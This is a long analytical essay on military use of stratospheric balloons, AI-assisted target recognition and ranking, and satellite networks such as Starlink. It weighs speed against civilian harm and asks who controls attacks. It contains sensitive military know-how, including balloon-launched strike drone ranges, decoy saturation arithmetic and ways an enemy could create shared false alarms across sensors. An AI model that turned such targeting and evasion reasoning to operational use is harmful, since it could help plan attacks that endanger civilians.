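Breaking Defense reported in October 2024 that the Army was considering drones dropped from balloons but had not formally asked industry for any. One possible use was to attack ground-based jammers and satellite control stations. By mid-2026, soldiers had flown both armed and unarmed versions. TWZ reported that a balloon made by the American company Urban Sky released an Apollo-R surveillance drone during the Pacific exercise Valiant Shield 2026.

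The armed test took place a month earlier at African Lion 2026, the exercise off Morocco. The special forces soldiers launched their six balloons from an Army landing vessel over several days, with engineers on site to help. They deliberately brought one down in the sea, and the other five came down on land up to 90 km away, according to DVIDS. Naval News reported that the system came from the American company Mach Industries and that the drones were one-way weapons, which destroy themselves when they hit the target.

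All the drones hit their targets, but the trial was small, and the account comes from the Army office that sponsored it. Neither report mentions an air defence or a jammer. The distance was also modest, since the Army's standard guided rockets already reach about 70 km. The main gain was that a small team of soldiers launching balloons could strike well inland from a ship without a rocket launcher or aircraft.

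A drone dropped from a greater height can glide farther. Ignoring wind, a drone that glides 10 m forward for every metre it falls could travel 180 km without an engine if released at 18 km. At an average speed of 150 km/h, the glide would take more than an hour. Even approval given at the moment of release would therefore be more than an hour old when the drone struck, unless the drone could send back a new picture and an officer could then confirm or cancel the attack.

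The US Army has not decided how far to take its use of the stratosphere. At a conference in October 2026, an Army official said that balloons would be harder to use as weapons than as sensors, but that the Army had ruled nothing out (Seck, 2026, *Killer balloons an option as US Army seeks to 'exploit the stratosphere'*). Colonel Joseph Mroszczyk, who runs a space directorate in the Army's missile defence command, told reporters there that he wanted "a family of stratospheric systems", including balloons of all sizes.

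The head of that command at first doubted that balloons were useful, but by October 2026 was calling them "game-changing", according to Trevithick. The Army's deployment to the Middle East shows that commanders wanted balloons in a real conflict, which no exercise can show. It does not settle the argument over whether balloons can survive, because that would require knowing how many the Army launched, how many it lost and what they found.

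### China, Ukraine and Russia

Some of China's balloon and airship flights in the Pacific gather intelligence, according to Trevithick, and Taiwan has repeatedly reported Chinese balloons over or near the island. Chinese engineers have also worked on attacks by groups of drones. A diagram by researchers at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, published in the *International Journal of Micro Air Vehicles*, shows a balloon releasing drones and a satellite relaying their data to a control post. That design has the same weakness as the American balloons that rely on Starlink, because it also depends on a satellite link.

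Most public evidence about the Chinese programme comes from foreign governments and journalists who observed the balloons. They can establish that a balloon flew and sometimes what hung beneath it. They know much less about how good its data were, who had authority over the flight or whether China has armed any balloon.

China's lead, which some American supporters cite as a reason to catch up, is a weak argument by itself because the wind affects the two countries' balloons differently. In winter, the stratospheric wind over the middle latitudes blows mostly from west to east, which carries Chinese balloons out over the Pacific and American ones away from China. In summer, the wind above about 20 km mostly reverses.

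The war in Ukraine provides evidence from combat, though mostly from lower altitudes. TWZ reports the use of surveillance balloons, decoys and, to a limited extent, drones launched from balloons. Ukraine has also sent balloons carrying explosives against Russia. In February 2023 officials in Kyiv reported about six Russian balloons over the city and said that air defences had shot most of them down. The officials suspected that Russia had sent the balloons to expose and use up those defences, and that some carried reflectors to make them more visible to radar. If so, the balloons served part of their purpose by drawing Ukrainian fire. Poland is building an early-warning radar network on tethered balloons because it fears that the fighting could spread.

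### Saturation and the SWARMS exercise

Evans cited the decoys in Ukraine when he explained the Army's plan for a mass launch. He said that if many balloons arrive together, the defender cannot tell which are decoys, sensors or weapons, and has to act "as if any of it could kill them."

Suppose an army launches 200 balloons, of which 20 carry sensors and the rest are decoys. A defender who has 50 missiles, hits with every shot and cannot tell sensors from decoys will destroy five sensors on average. If the defender can pick out the sensors, 20 missiles are enough to destroy them all. The argument for saturation therefore depends on convincing decoys. A sensor that sends pictures can be identified by its transmissions, so the decoys need to transmit something similar, which makes them more expensive.

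The Army planned to test a swarm of balloons in 2026 in an exercise called SWARMS (Swarming Worldwide Autonomous Reconnaissance in the Multi-domain System). Breaking Defense's *Army doubles balloons for upcoming SWARMS demo, adds NORAD to the mix* (2025) reports that the plan grew from about 100 balloons to 200. Soldiers would launch them in waves from islands and ships within 1,000 miles of Hawaii. Some would be plain decoys, and others would carry sensors, jammers or mock weapons. NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for air attack, offered to track the balloons with its ground radars to learn what an enemy swarm would look like. Those radar tracks could have been the most useful result, since they would show whether a defender can tell the balloons carrying sensors from the decoys.

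The Army does not appear to have held the exercise. TWZ still called it "upcoming" in July 2026, and Aviation Week's *Army Interest Ballooning For Stratospheric Operations* (2026) reported in October that the Army planned to test balloons and stratospheric payloads the following year. No published results show whether 200 balloons could work as a group or confuse a radar.

The Army's ambitions have kept growing anyway. In October 2026, Altman described plans to send hundreds of balloons over enemy territory at the start of a war. Woody (2026) reported in *US Army looks to high-flying balloons to help see, strike* that soldiers wanted balloons to extend their reach along the first island chain, which runs from Japan through Taiwan to the Philippines. China keeps many of its air defences along the nearby coast, so balloons there would face a much harder test than any the Army has described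 in public.

Even the SWARMS plan left out the problem that worried Hall. The balloons would not collect and pass on live intelligence, because the Army had not worked out how to handle data from so many machines. Several companies would supply the balloons, each with its own way of controlling them. Evans hoped to address this in a second exercise in 2027.

Two hundred balloons with cameras would send back far more pictures than the analysts of 2003 had to handle, and commanders would want answers before the balloons drifted away. Software on each balloon could look for targets and send down only what it finds. *Army, J-7 to Evaluate Balloon-Based ISR Capability* (Smith, 2026) reports that the Army and the Joint Staff planned to test a sensor of this kind, Project Wallabee. Analysts would have fewer pictures to examine, but they would no longer see what the software had passed over.

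## How targets are found and chosen from above

A main argument for using software to look for targets is the data overload that worried Hall. Joseph Votel, a retired general who once commanded American forces in the Middle East, told Schogol, a reporter for Task & Purpose, that much of what the military collected went unexamined for lack of analysts. Votel favours using artificial intelligence to help select targets because it can go through the data much faster than people.

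The software saves time mostly by discarding data. If a balloon photographs a missile launcher at noon, an officer may see it a few minutes later as a symbol on a map. By then, the software has discarded most of the information that could show that the symbol is wrong.

### Recognising a target on board

A launcher under trees or outside the frame leaves no trace in the sensor data, so nobody reviewing the results can tell an empty forest from one with a launcher hidden in it.

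Target-recognition software is usually a neural network trained on thousands of pictures in which people have marked the vehicles. It searches each new picture for similar shapes and gives every candidate a label and a score, such as "launcher, 0.83". It then drops candidates that score below a threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but makes the software miss more real launchers. If the threshold is 0.8 and a launcher under a camouflage net scores 0.6, the analyst gets no alert and never learns that the software had found a possible launcher.

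The US Army also works on "aided" target recognition, which marks objects for a soldier to judge. *C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS* (Lafontaine, 2025) describes an effort to put it on small drones so that infantry squads find targets faster. The soldier makes the final decision about each marked object but may never look at the unmarked ones.

The limited speed of the radio link is a strong reason to detect targets on board a balloon or satellite. A black-and-white picture of 100 million pixels holds about 800 megabits. At 40 megabits a second, the speed Aerostar gives for its balloons, one picture takes 20 seconds to send. A report with a vehicle's label, score, time and position takes up about 100 bytes, so 1,000 reports can be sent in a fiftieth of a second. Adding a small picture of each vehicle, 64 pixels square, raises the total to just under a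 second.

An army can therefore send its analysts a small picture to check. But if each pixel covers 30 cm of ground, the picture shows a square only 19 m wide. A school 50 m from a truck in the picture would not appear.

The European company Sapient Perception is adapting its recognition software for high-altitude platforms with European Union funding, according to sUAS News' *Sapient Perception Goes Stratospheric* (2026), a company announcement. The company aims to track small objects over large areas, including ships that hide their identity, without overloading the link to the ground.

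A system that detects a target must also work out where it is. Inknowvation's *SBIR-STTR Award* describes a study that the balloon maker Urban Sky planned with the University of Colorado Boulder. The balloon would find hot spots in an image, estimate their position on the ground using only its own motion sensors, and put the result in a message small enough to send immediately. This method would help if an enemy jammed satellite navigation, but small errors in the camera's angle can cause large errors in position. From 20 km up, an error of 0.1 degrees shifts the estimated position of a point directly below the balloon by 35 m, and that of a vehicle 100 km to the side by about 900 m, which could place it in another village.

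### Project Wallabee

In June 2026 the US Army's intelligence staff and the Joint Staff's training and experimentation directorate, J-7, prepared to test target-recognition software on a stratospheric balloon. Breaking Defense's *Army, J-7 to test new sensor with high-altitude balloon in coming days* reported that Project Wallabee combined an Urban Sky balloon, a small sensor and software from the American company Applied Intuition. The military had not tried the balloon and the software together before.

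Andrew Evans, the Army intelligence official who also promoted the balloon swarm, said the Army had found that sensors for the stratosphere were not mature. The sensors it had funded until then were too heavy, used too much power and could not cope with large temperature swings.

Weight severely limits what small balloons can carry. One Urban Sky model floats as high as 61,000 feet (18.6 km) and carries 4 to 12 pounds (1.8 to 5.4 kg), according to Urban Sky's *Systems*. A computer that draws 30 watts uses 720 watt-hours in a day. Batteries that store 400 watt-hours per kilogram would have to weigh 1.8 kg to supply that, which at the low end of the range leaves no weight for a camera or a radio. Solar panels would help by day. A neural network on such a balloon probably has to be smaller than one on the ground, and smaller networks generally make more mistakes.

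Wallabee shows that the Army wants target recognition in the stratosphere, but not yet how well it works there, because the Army has published no results. Just before the test, Evans said the Army was "not yet ready to declare" success and that the lessons would inform later experiments.

Useful results would include how many vehicles the software missed as well as how many it found. To count the misses, engineers need the original pictures, which are stored in the payload's memory. If an army loses the payload over enemy territory, it has no other record of what the software missed.

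### Following vehicles from orbit

A photograph shows where a truck was at one moment, while a radar satellite can detect that it is moving by the Doppler effect, the change in an echo's frequency when an object moves towards or away from the radar. But the satellite itself travels at about 7.5 km a second, so echoes from stationary ground shift in frequency too. One solution is to mount two antennas one behind the other along the satellite's path. The second antenna passes through the first one's position less than a thousandth of a second later, and a computer subtracts one set of echoes from the other. The echoes from buildings and parked cars cancel out, leaving those from moving objects.

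This method discards everything that stands still, so a launcher that stops to fire disappears from the track. A truck driving straight across the radar's line of sight also disappears, because its distance from the satellite hardly changes.

Motion also makes a vehicle appear in the wrong place on a radar image. The error is roughly R·v/V, where R is the distance to the vehicle, v its speed towards or away from the radar, and V the satellite's speed. For a truck 700 km away approaching at 10 m/s, the error is about 930 m. Software can correct the error by measuring the truck's speed or by assuming the truck is on a road, though the second method fails if the software picks the wrong road.

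Following one truck for an hour requires many satellites, since each has the truck in view for only a few minutes. At 60 km/h, a truck can travel 10 km in a ten-minute gap, so it could be anywhere within about 300 square km. A one-minute gap reduces that to about 3 square km. After each gap, software has to identify which truck in the new data is the one it was tracking, and a wrong match on a busy road transfers the label "launcher" to an innocent vehicle.

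The US Space Force and the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs American spy satellites, are developing radar satellites to take over some of the work of the E-8 JSTARS, an aircraft that tracked ground vehicles until the Air Force retired it in 2023. Little about the satellites' performance is public. China launched a camera satellite, Yaogan-41, into geostationary orbit in December 2023. Chinese state media described it as a tool for surveying land and estimating crops. American analysts think it can follow ships, but a truck is a much harder target from 35,800 km.

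Satellites also do more of their own processing. In 2020 the European Space Agency launched a small satellite, PhiSat-1, whose software deleted cloudy pictures before sending the rest down. Deleting cloudy pictures is fairly safe, but a picture that is 90% cloud may show a launcher in the other 10%.

In May 2025 China launched the first 12 satellites of a planned network of 2,800 that would analyse data in orbit. Zhejiang Lab, a state-backed research institute, and the company ADA Space present it as a civilian project. No public evidence shows that it selects military targets, but software that finds ships for a port authority could also find them for a navy.

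Airforce Technology's *Sensor to shooter* (2026) reports that Golden Dome, the US missile defence programme ordered in January 2025, includes data centres in orbit, and that SpaceX is building nearly every layer of the system. Tracking a missile is in one way easier than tracking a truck, because a burning rocket engine is very bright and few civilian objects look like one.

### Combining and ranking detections in Maven

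Detections from balloons, satellites, drones and intercepted radio signals go into a fusion system, software that matches reports of the same object and puts them on one map. The main American example is Palantir's Maven Smart System. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to analyse drone video. CNN reported in May 2026 that Maven had replaced eight or nine systems, and that people used to move detections from one to another.

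Every American combatant command uses Maven, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). In March 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg wrote that making Maven a program of record, with its own lasting place in the budget, would secure its funding.

Sensor fusion can hide uncertainty that an analyst would want to know about. Suppose a balloon detects a launcher and a satellite relays the report to another headquarters. If the fusion system treats the relayed copy as a second sighting, the map shows the launcher as confirmed by two sensors when only one detected it. The system can also merge two trucks that are close together into one symbol.

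The next step is to draw up a list of targets from the map. In the war with Iran that began in February 2026, the American military combined Maven with Anthropic's AI model Claude to search classified data from satellites and other sources. The software suggested hundreds of targets with precise locations, according to the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become an 'AI-first fighting force'*, citing the Washington Post. The Brennan Center, an American legal institute, adds that AI reportedly ranked the targets and assessed whether attacks on them would be legal.

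A ranking must weigh a target's military importance against factors such as how soon it may move and which weapons can reach it. Someone chose how much each factor counts, possibly months earlier and for a different campaign. A commander who has time to review only 50 targets will not see the 51st, even if a person would have ranked it first.

Newer tools may shorten this step further. In *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'*, Tucker (2026) reported on software agents, programs that carry out a task in several steps without new instructions at each one. If a target list changes every few seconds, an officer has little time to ask why an entry has moved to the top.

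The officer who approves the attack may see a small picture, a label, a position and a suggested weapon. The officer does not see the pictures that raised no alert, the candidates just below the threshold, or anyone who walked up to the truck after the balloon photographed it. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may therefore not be enough to ensure control, according to *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (Oliverio, 2026).

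If a weapon acts without approval, nobody checks even the small picture. Ross Coffman, a retired American general, told Schogol that China, Russia, North Korea and Iran want weapons that fire automatically when a sensor detects movement. There is too little public evidence from those countries to show how much progress they have made.

### Why most alerts can be false

Even accurate software produces mostly false alarms when it searches for something rare. The following hypothetical figures illustrate this.

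Suppose a region contains 100,000 vehicles, of which 100 are missile launchers. The software detects 95% of launchers and mistakes 1% of other vehicles for launchers. It correctly reports 95 launchers, misses five, and wrongly reports 999 other vehicles. Of the 1,094 alerts, 8.7% are real.

More than 91 in 100 of the software's alerts are wrong, because other vehicles outnumber launchers by about a thousand to one and the software mistakes one in 100 of them for a launcher. An officer who heard that the software was "95% accurate" might expect 95 alerts in 100 to be right. For 90% of the alerts to be real, the software would have to mistake only about one vehicle in 9,500 for a launcher.

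A second sensor can filter out many of the false alerts if it makes different mistakes. Suppose a radar with the same error rates checks every alert from the camera, and the system reports only vehicles that both identify as launchers. The radar confirms 95% of the 95 real launchers, or about 90, and 1% of the 999 false ones, or about 10. Now 90% of the alerts are real, though the system misses ten launchers instead of five.

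This improvement depends on the two sensors making independent errors. If both mistake the same timber trucks for launchers, the second sensor raises confidence in the alert without making it more accurate. If the radar repeats even a tenth of the camera's false alarms because of a shared flaw, about 109 false alarms get through and fewer than half of the alerts are real.

| Illustration: 100 launchers among 100,000 vehicles | Launchers found | False alarms | Share of alerts that are real |
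|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 95 | 999 | 8.7% |
| Two sensors with independent errors | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| Two sensors that share a tenth of their false alarms | 90 | 109 | 45% |
| Two sensors that make exactly the same errors | 95 | 999 | 8.7% |

Evans told Breaking Defense that he wants sensors on the ground, in the air, in the stratosphere and in space, so that an enemy cannot concentrate on defeating one kind. For identifying targets, however, it matters more that the sensors make different mistakes than that they operate at many heights. Cameras on a balloon and a satellite may run the same software, trained on the same pictures, and so may make the same mistakes. A camera and a radio receiver are more likely to fail in different ways.

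An enemy can also create a shared flaw on purpose. A hundred decoys that triggered both sensors as often as real launchers do would add about 90 false alarms, so fewer than half of the alerts would be real. During the Vietnam War, American forces scattered sensors in the jungles of Laos and used computers to find North Vietnamese supplies. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) calls that project mildly successful at best and says the enemy easily fooled it.

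An analyst can serve as the second sensor, but checking 1,094 alerts takes more than 36 hours of work at two minutes each, or about six hours at 20 seconds each. Israeli operators reportedly spent 20 seconds approving each target from Lavender, a system that listed people to attack in Gaza, according to *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?* (Wondrasek, 2026).

The analyst's errors may not be independent either, because people tend to accept a machine's answer (automation bias). Wondrasek describes a proposal by the writer Eli Talbert to hide the software's confidence score until the analyst has recorded a first judgment. In the illustration, this would make the analyst more like a separate sensor.

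The best way to reduce false alarms is often to search fewer vehicles. If other intelligence points to a base with 10 launchers among 100 vehicles, the same software finds nine or ten of the launchers and raises about one false alarm. Recognition software can thus be reliable at a known missile base but useless for searching a whole province from the stratosphere.

### Evidence on accuracy

The best-known public accuracy figures for Maven are nearly three years old. Bloomberg reported in February 2024 that soldiers of the XVIII Airborne Corps, a US Army headquarters that tested the system, identified tanks correctly 84% of the time. Maven was correct about 60% of the time, and less than 30% in snow.

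In 2021 Daniel Simpson, an Air Force general, described an experimental program that had learned to find a missile seen at an angle. On pictures taken from almost overhead, it was right about 25% of the time but reported 90% confidence. The program was poorly prepared for that view, and a balloon that sees some vehicles from above and others from far to the side would encounter many such views in one flight.

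Image recognition has improved a great deal since then, so these figures probably understate what the current software can do. No comparable figures for current versions are public.

Most of the evidence concerns speed. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) write in *Beyond Targeting* that a team of 20 in the XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven to do targeting work that had needed 2,000 people in 2003. Modern War Institute's *Targeting at Machine Speed*, a summary of research from the US Military Academy at West Point, calls time the "most compelling performance metric" for AI in targeting. Time is easier to measure than accuracy, since checking whether the software identified a target correctly may require someone to inspect the wreckage.

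Testing a model alone also leaves out the people who use it. Shoker and Dorsey (2026) argue in *Testing the Limits* that current evaluations provide little information about how a model performs with people under time pressure. A model might find 95% of launchers on a test set and still lead to worse decisions if tired officers stop questioning it. A slightly less accurate model that showed them how uncertain its results were could lead to better decisions.

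### The revised targeting doctrine

In June 2026 Bloomberg reported that the Pentagon had approved a new version of its joint targeting doctrine in April without announcing it. The doctrine is official guidance on how all the American services should choose and attack targets. According to a summary of the report in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026), a human operator starts each action under the existing approach, but the new version describes future systems in which AI could start some steps while a person supervises.

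The doctrine refers to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring," according to Bloomberg's reporting, which Wondrasek quotes. Under that wording, an officer could still have to approve any attack, because the software might only initiate actions such as turning a satellite's camera towards a suspicious truck, requesting a second picture from a balloon or adding the truck to a list. The wording therefore doesn't support Wondrasek's conclusion that the doctrine ends the assumption that a human always pulls the trigger. A defence official told Bloomberg that the Pentagon's AI tools do not select and strike targets by themselves.

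But letting software start those earlier steps still gives it some power. If it chooses where the satellite looks next, it also determines which places nobody looks at. If it adds trucks to the list unless someone objects, an analyst too busy to check has in effect approved them. The doctrine reportedly warns against "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight", but Wondrasek writes that it gives no ethical guidelines.

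The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Quarterly Newsletter* (2026) partly confirms that the joint targeting doctrine changed. It reports that the service updated its own targeting doctrine to match, revising 50 definitions and adding requirements on reducing harm to civilians, but it does not confirm the wording on AI. Only the 2018 edition of the joint doctrine is public, so outsiders cannot tell which steps software may start or what the supervisor must check.

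Directive 3000.09 covers only weapons, so it does not govern systems that support target development or recommend attacks. A House proposal would require the Pentagon to write guidelines for those systems, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*.

### Fewer mistakes or more attacks

Supporters argue that better sensing spares civilians. A balloon that watches a building for two days can show that families live there, which one satellite picture might miss. Knowing a target's position more exactly allows an attacker to use a smaller warhead. Software can search for signs of civilians as well as for launchers. HCSS (2025), a Dutch research institute, is mainly concerned with the risks of such tools but accepts that they can help prevent violations of the laws of war.

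HCSS warns that the same tools may reduce proportionality to a calculation. Proportionality is the legal rule against attacks whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. A program can estimate that an attack would kill three civilians, but deciding whether that is excessive requires judging how much the military advantage is worth. Displaying the estimate may make it look as if the software has already made that judgment.

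The other objection is that faster targeting leads to more attacks, which can kill more civilians overall even if each attack is safer. If an army carries out 100 attacks and 4% hit the wrong target, it makes four mistakes. If better sensors reduce the error rate to 1% but the army carries out 1,000 attacks, it makes ten.

The war with Iran offers some evidence for this. American forces hit more than 2,000 targets in about the first week, 1,000 of them within 24 hours, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign, described it as nearly double the scale of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003. A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds, but officers could have spent longer on each because many teams worked at once and planners had probably prepared some of the targets long before.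 The number of attacks also depended on the supply of missiles and aircraft and on the decision to go to war, so the comparison with 2003 cannot show how many attacks were due to AI.

Early in the war, an American strike mistakenly hit a girls' school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. Marijan's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* reports that at least 157 people were killed, most of them students, and Wondrasek cites an estimate of 120 children. American forces were using AI at the time, but that does not establish that software suggested the school. Marijan argues that faster targeting reduces human judgment to a procedure, while Global Security Review's *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (2026) maintains that human judgment remained central to targeting in the war.

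The evidence that AI speeds up targeting is much stronger than the evidence that it protects civilians. Speed and civilian protection need not conflict. A headquarters that can do the work of 2,000 people with 20 could assign another 200 to look for civilians near each target and still save most of the staff. Cooper praised AI for its speed. He wrote in March 2026 that it could cut work that had taken hours or days to seconds, and that people would always make the final decision on what to shoot.

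## How satellite networks move the power to decide

An officer who approves a strike from a screen depends on a network to receive the picture and send the order, and that network increasingly runs through satellites. People who were once too far away to take part in an attack can now use the network to order, request or block one. They include generals on other continents, soldiers in small units, the engineers who set the network's rules and the company that owns it.

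### How linked satellites carry data

Without crosslinks to other satellites, a satellite can relay a message immediately only between two points that are both within its line of sight. A satellite at 550 km is too low to have both a balloon near Guam and a headquarters in Hawaii, 6,000 km away, in view at once. It would have to store the balloon's message until a ground station came into view.

With crosslinks, the satellite over the balloon passes the message by laser to a neighbour, which passes it on until a satellite in view of the destination sends it down. The signal takes about 33 milliseconds to travel 10,000 km, and even with the delay added by equipment on each satellite, the message can arrive in well under a second. If an officer then takes two minutes to read it and decide, those two minutes make up nearly all of the delay.

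Lasers carry more data than radio and are hard to jam. A beam that spreads by 20 millionths of a radian is 40 m wide after 2,000 km, so an enemy would have to be almost in line with it to interfere. Because the beam is so narrow, each satellite has to aim precisely at a moving neighbour.

The Space Development Agency, part of the US Space Force, is building a military network of this kind about 1,000 km up. Some of its satellites track missiles, and others relay data, including over Link 16, a radio network that American and allied aircraft, ships and air defence batteries already use. Link 16 normally reaches only to the horizon, but a satellite relay could let a fighter receive a target's position from a sensor on another continent without a new radio. In February 2025, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, warned that the agency had not fully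 demonstrated its laser links in orbit. The agency launched its first operational satellites that September.

SpaceX's Starlink is far larger, with more than 9,000 satellites. Starshield, the version SpaceX developed for governments, includes a more heavily encrypted service that runs over the ordinary Starlink satellites. The name also covers a set of satellites that the US government has bought for itself, including a spy constellation for the National Reconnaissance Office, according to The Straits Times' *Order to limit Starshield for Ukraine came from inside White House* (2026), a Reuters report. The Pentagon is Starshield's biggest customer.

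### Generals who direct single attacks

On the first night of the war in Afghanistan, in October 2001, a Predator drone followed a convoy that American officers believed was carrying the Taliban's leader, Mullah Omar. Satellites carried its video to a crew at CIA headquarters in Virginia, to General Tommy Franks, who was running the war from Florida, and to the air operations centre in Saudi Arabia. Chris Woods recounted in *The Atlantic* in 2015 that Franks withheld permission to bomb the building where the convoy stopped. The drone crew then fired a missile at a vehicle outside, and Omar escaped. The air commanders in Saudi Arabia, who had jets ready to bomb the building, did not know who had ordered the shot.

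Franks had always had the authority to order such a shot. The satellite link let him use it on one vehicle more than 12,000 km away, without involving the officers running the air campaign. Such central control makes most sense when a single mistake could have political consequences, and Franks was reportedly worried about civilians near the building.

A satellite network that covers a whole war lets senior leaders step into any engagement but not into most of them, because a general can watch one convoy but not fifty. Subordinates who know that a general may be watching might also wait for approval they do not need. American doctrine favours "mission command", in which a commander states the aim and leaves the method to subordinates, but a live video feed makes it harder for commanders not to interfere.

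### Small units that call on distant weapons

The same war showed a risk of letting a few soldiers call in a heavy bomber directly. On 5 December 2001, an air controller with a Special Forces team near Kandahar changed the battery in a GPS receiver. The receiver restarted showing its own position instead of the target's, and the team sent those coordinates to a B-52. The bomb killed three American soldiers and several of their Afghan allies. A headquarters that plotted the coordinates on a map might have noticed that they matched the team's position, but the strike would have taken longer.

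GIS Arta, a Ukrainian program, has shortened the path further. It takes a target marked by a scout or a drone crew and offers it to artillery and rocket crews within range. Units often connect through Starlink. According to press reports in 2022, the time from sighting to firing fell from about 20 minutes to as little as one. The crew that found the target may never have worked with the battery that attacks it.

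Sending a drone crew's request for fire straight to the battery saves time, which matters when the target is a truck that may drive off in five minutes. But the battalion and brigade staffs who used to handle these requests also knew things the drone crew might not, such as where friendly patrols were or which village still had people in it. If requests no longer go through them, the software has to include that information or the battery will fire without it.

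### Rules for routing and priority

Staff officers also used to decide whose request mattered most. On a busy network, software now makes many of these decisions by following rules. Suppose a satellite can deliver 100 megabits a second to one area, and 30 units there each want a video stream of 5 megabits a second. Only 20 can have one. If the rule favours units under fire, a medical convoy looking for a safe road may get no video, even though no officer refused its request.

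Other rules match weapons to targets. *Sensor-to-shooter is a decision, not a wire* (Gopalaswamy and Dant, 2026) gives the example of the Red Sea, where warships shot down hundreds of Houthi drones with interceptors that cost a hundred times as much as their targets. A rule that always picks the weapon most likely to hit would keep firing those expensive interceptors. A rule that counted cost would save missiles for later but let more drones through. Whoever chose between these rules would be deciding how much risk the crews should run.

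Gopalaswamy and Dant found no contract awarded so far for Golden Dome that covers the rules that would connect its sensors to its weapons. They warn that a single provider would gain leverage over the government, so they want the government to specify these rules itself and hire an integrator that favours no supplier. They write from inside the defence industry, and integration contractors would profit from their proposal. The war in Ukraine nevertheless supports their warning.

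In early 2026, after Russian forces had mounted Starlink terminals on attack drones, SpaceX worked with Ukraine to block terminals that Ukraine had not registered, which cut off many Russian units. In October, a different rule disconnected Ukraine's own military-grade terminals when they moved faster than 160 km/h. *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits* (Cook, 2026) reports that some of Ukraine's most-used drones had been flying at twice that speed.

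Ukrainian pilots use the service to ram Russian attack drones with interceptors and to strike depots and command posts up to 200 km behind the front. The speed limit applied to both uses. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, said interceptors could no longer catch Russia's jet-powered Shahed drones, which were hitting electrical substations as a result. An interceptor chasing the older propeller-driven Shahed from behind would also have lost its link, because that drone cruises at about 185 km/h.

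Zelensky wanted the limit lifted, so he had reason to stress the damage. But Andrii Biletskyi, the commander of Ukraine's Third Army Corps, gave a similar account, saying that the changes had affected military operations only briefly and had harmed civilians more.

### Owners who can cut the service

SpaceX switched on Starlink in Ukraine in February 2022, within hours of a public request from the government, and Ukrainian units soon relied on it. That September Elon Musk, the company's chief executive, refused to extend coverage to Crimea for an attack by naval drones on the Russian fleet. Reuters reported in 2025 that he had also ordered engineers to cut service in parts of Ukraine during a counter-offensive in September 2022. SpaceX called the report inaccurate. In February 2023 the company said it had taken steps to stop Ukraine from using Starlink to control drones.

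The Pentagon signed a contract for Ukraine's satellite service in 2023. The dispute that began in October 2026 left even Congress unsure who decides how Ukraine uses that service, though a government that pays for a service might expect to decide how its ally uses it.

Meduza's *Ukrainian military says SpaceX restricted Starlink terminals without warning* (2026) relayed the first reports of the restrictions on 14 October. The Ukrainian outlet Militarnyi wrote in *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026) that SpaceX had acted at the White House's request. Two American officials and a Western one similarly told Reuters that the Pentagon's leaders had received a message that the service needed to be slowed. Washington was pressing Ukraine at the time to stop attacking Russian oil refineries. Five days later, CBS News' *Musk chose to restrict Ukraine's access to SpaceX satellite network, sources say*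 attributed the decision to Musk. PBS News' *Trump administration offers mixed messages on limits to Ukraine's Starshield access* (2026) described a "blame game" among officials and their allies.

Members of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee (2026) set out some of the contradictions in a letter to Musk on 13 November. They date the first disruption to 13–24 October. A second began on 12 November, the day Euronews published *Starlink restrictions in Ukraine are back, Zelenskyy says* (2026).

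| Who gave the account | Who limited the service |
|---|---|
| Officials who spoke to Reuters | Someone in the White House, whom they did not name |
| A senior US official | Not the president, who "never" made such a request |
| Musk | Only the US military or the president can limit Starshield |
| Pete Hegseth, defense secretary | SpaceX could do so under its terms of service |
| Marco Rubio, secretary of state | Decisions on Starlink access rest with SpaceX |
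| People who spoke to CBS News | Musk |
| SpaceX in November, according to Zelensky | Nobody; the cause was a technical problem |

The accounts in this table support different conclusions about who was responsible. In a letter to the White House, Rep. Liccardo and colleagues wrote that either a contractor made life-and-death decisions alone or the president ordered the restriction (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). A third possibility, consistent with both sets of anonymous sources, is that someone in the White House asked informally for the restriction and Musk agreed. In that case, an attack by Ukrainian drones could fail because of a conversation between two people who had no command over the forces involved.

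Investigators have made little progress. The Pentagon's inspector general told nine senators that the Air Force was better placed to answer their questions, according to EconoTimes' *Pentagon Watchdog Says Air Force Is Better Placed to Address Ukraine Inquiry* (2026). Jim Himes, who is due to chair the House Intelligence Committee from January 2027, has threatened to withhold money from systems that "the government will not fully control". Mollman notes in *Elon Musk's SpaceX faces funding threat over Ukraine satellite dispute* (2026) that Congress had imposed no restriction and that Himes might not have the votes.

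American forces have a stake in who controls Starlink because their Starshield service runs over the same satellites. The Pentagon has spent billions of dollars on Starlink and Starshield, and in 2025 the Air Force considered replacing some of the Space Development Agency's later satellites with MILNET, a network built by SpaceX. The government has some leverage, since SpaceX earns billions from federal contracts and would risk them by refusing an American commander. But cancelling a contract would take months to have an effect, while SpaceX can change a network setting immediately. Service can also stop suddenly by accident. In July 2025 a software failure at SpaceX cut off users worldwide, including units along the Ukrainian front, for about two and a half hours.

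A similar issue arose in artificial intelligence when the Pentagon designated Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, a supply-chain risk. The company had sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. A California court found a parallel designation to be unconstitutional retaliation, but in September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld this one by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). That argument is hard to reconcile with the statements by Hegseth and Rubio that SpaceX may restrict a service on which an ally's air defence depends.

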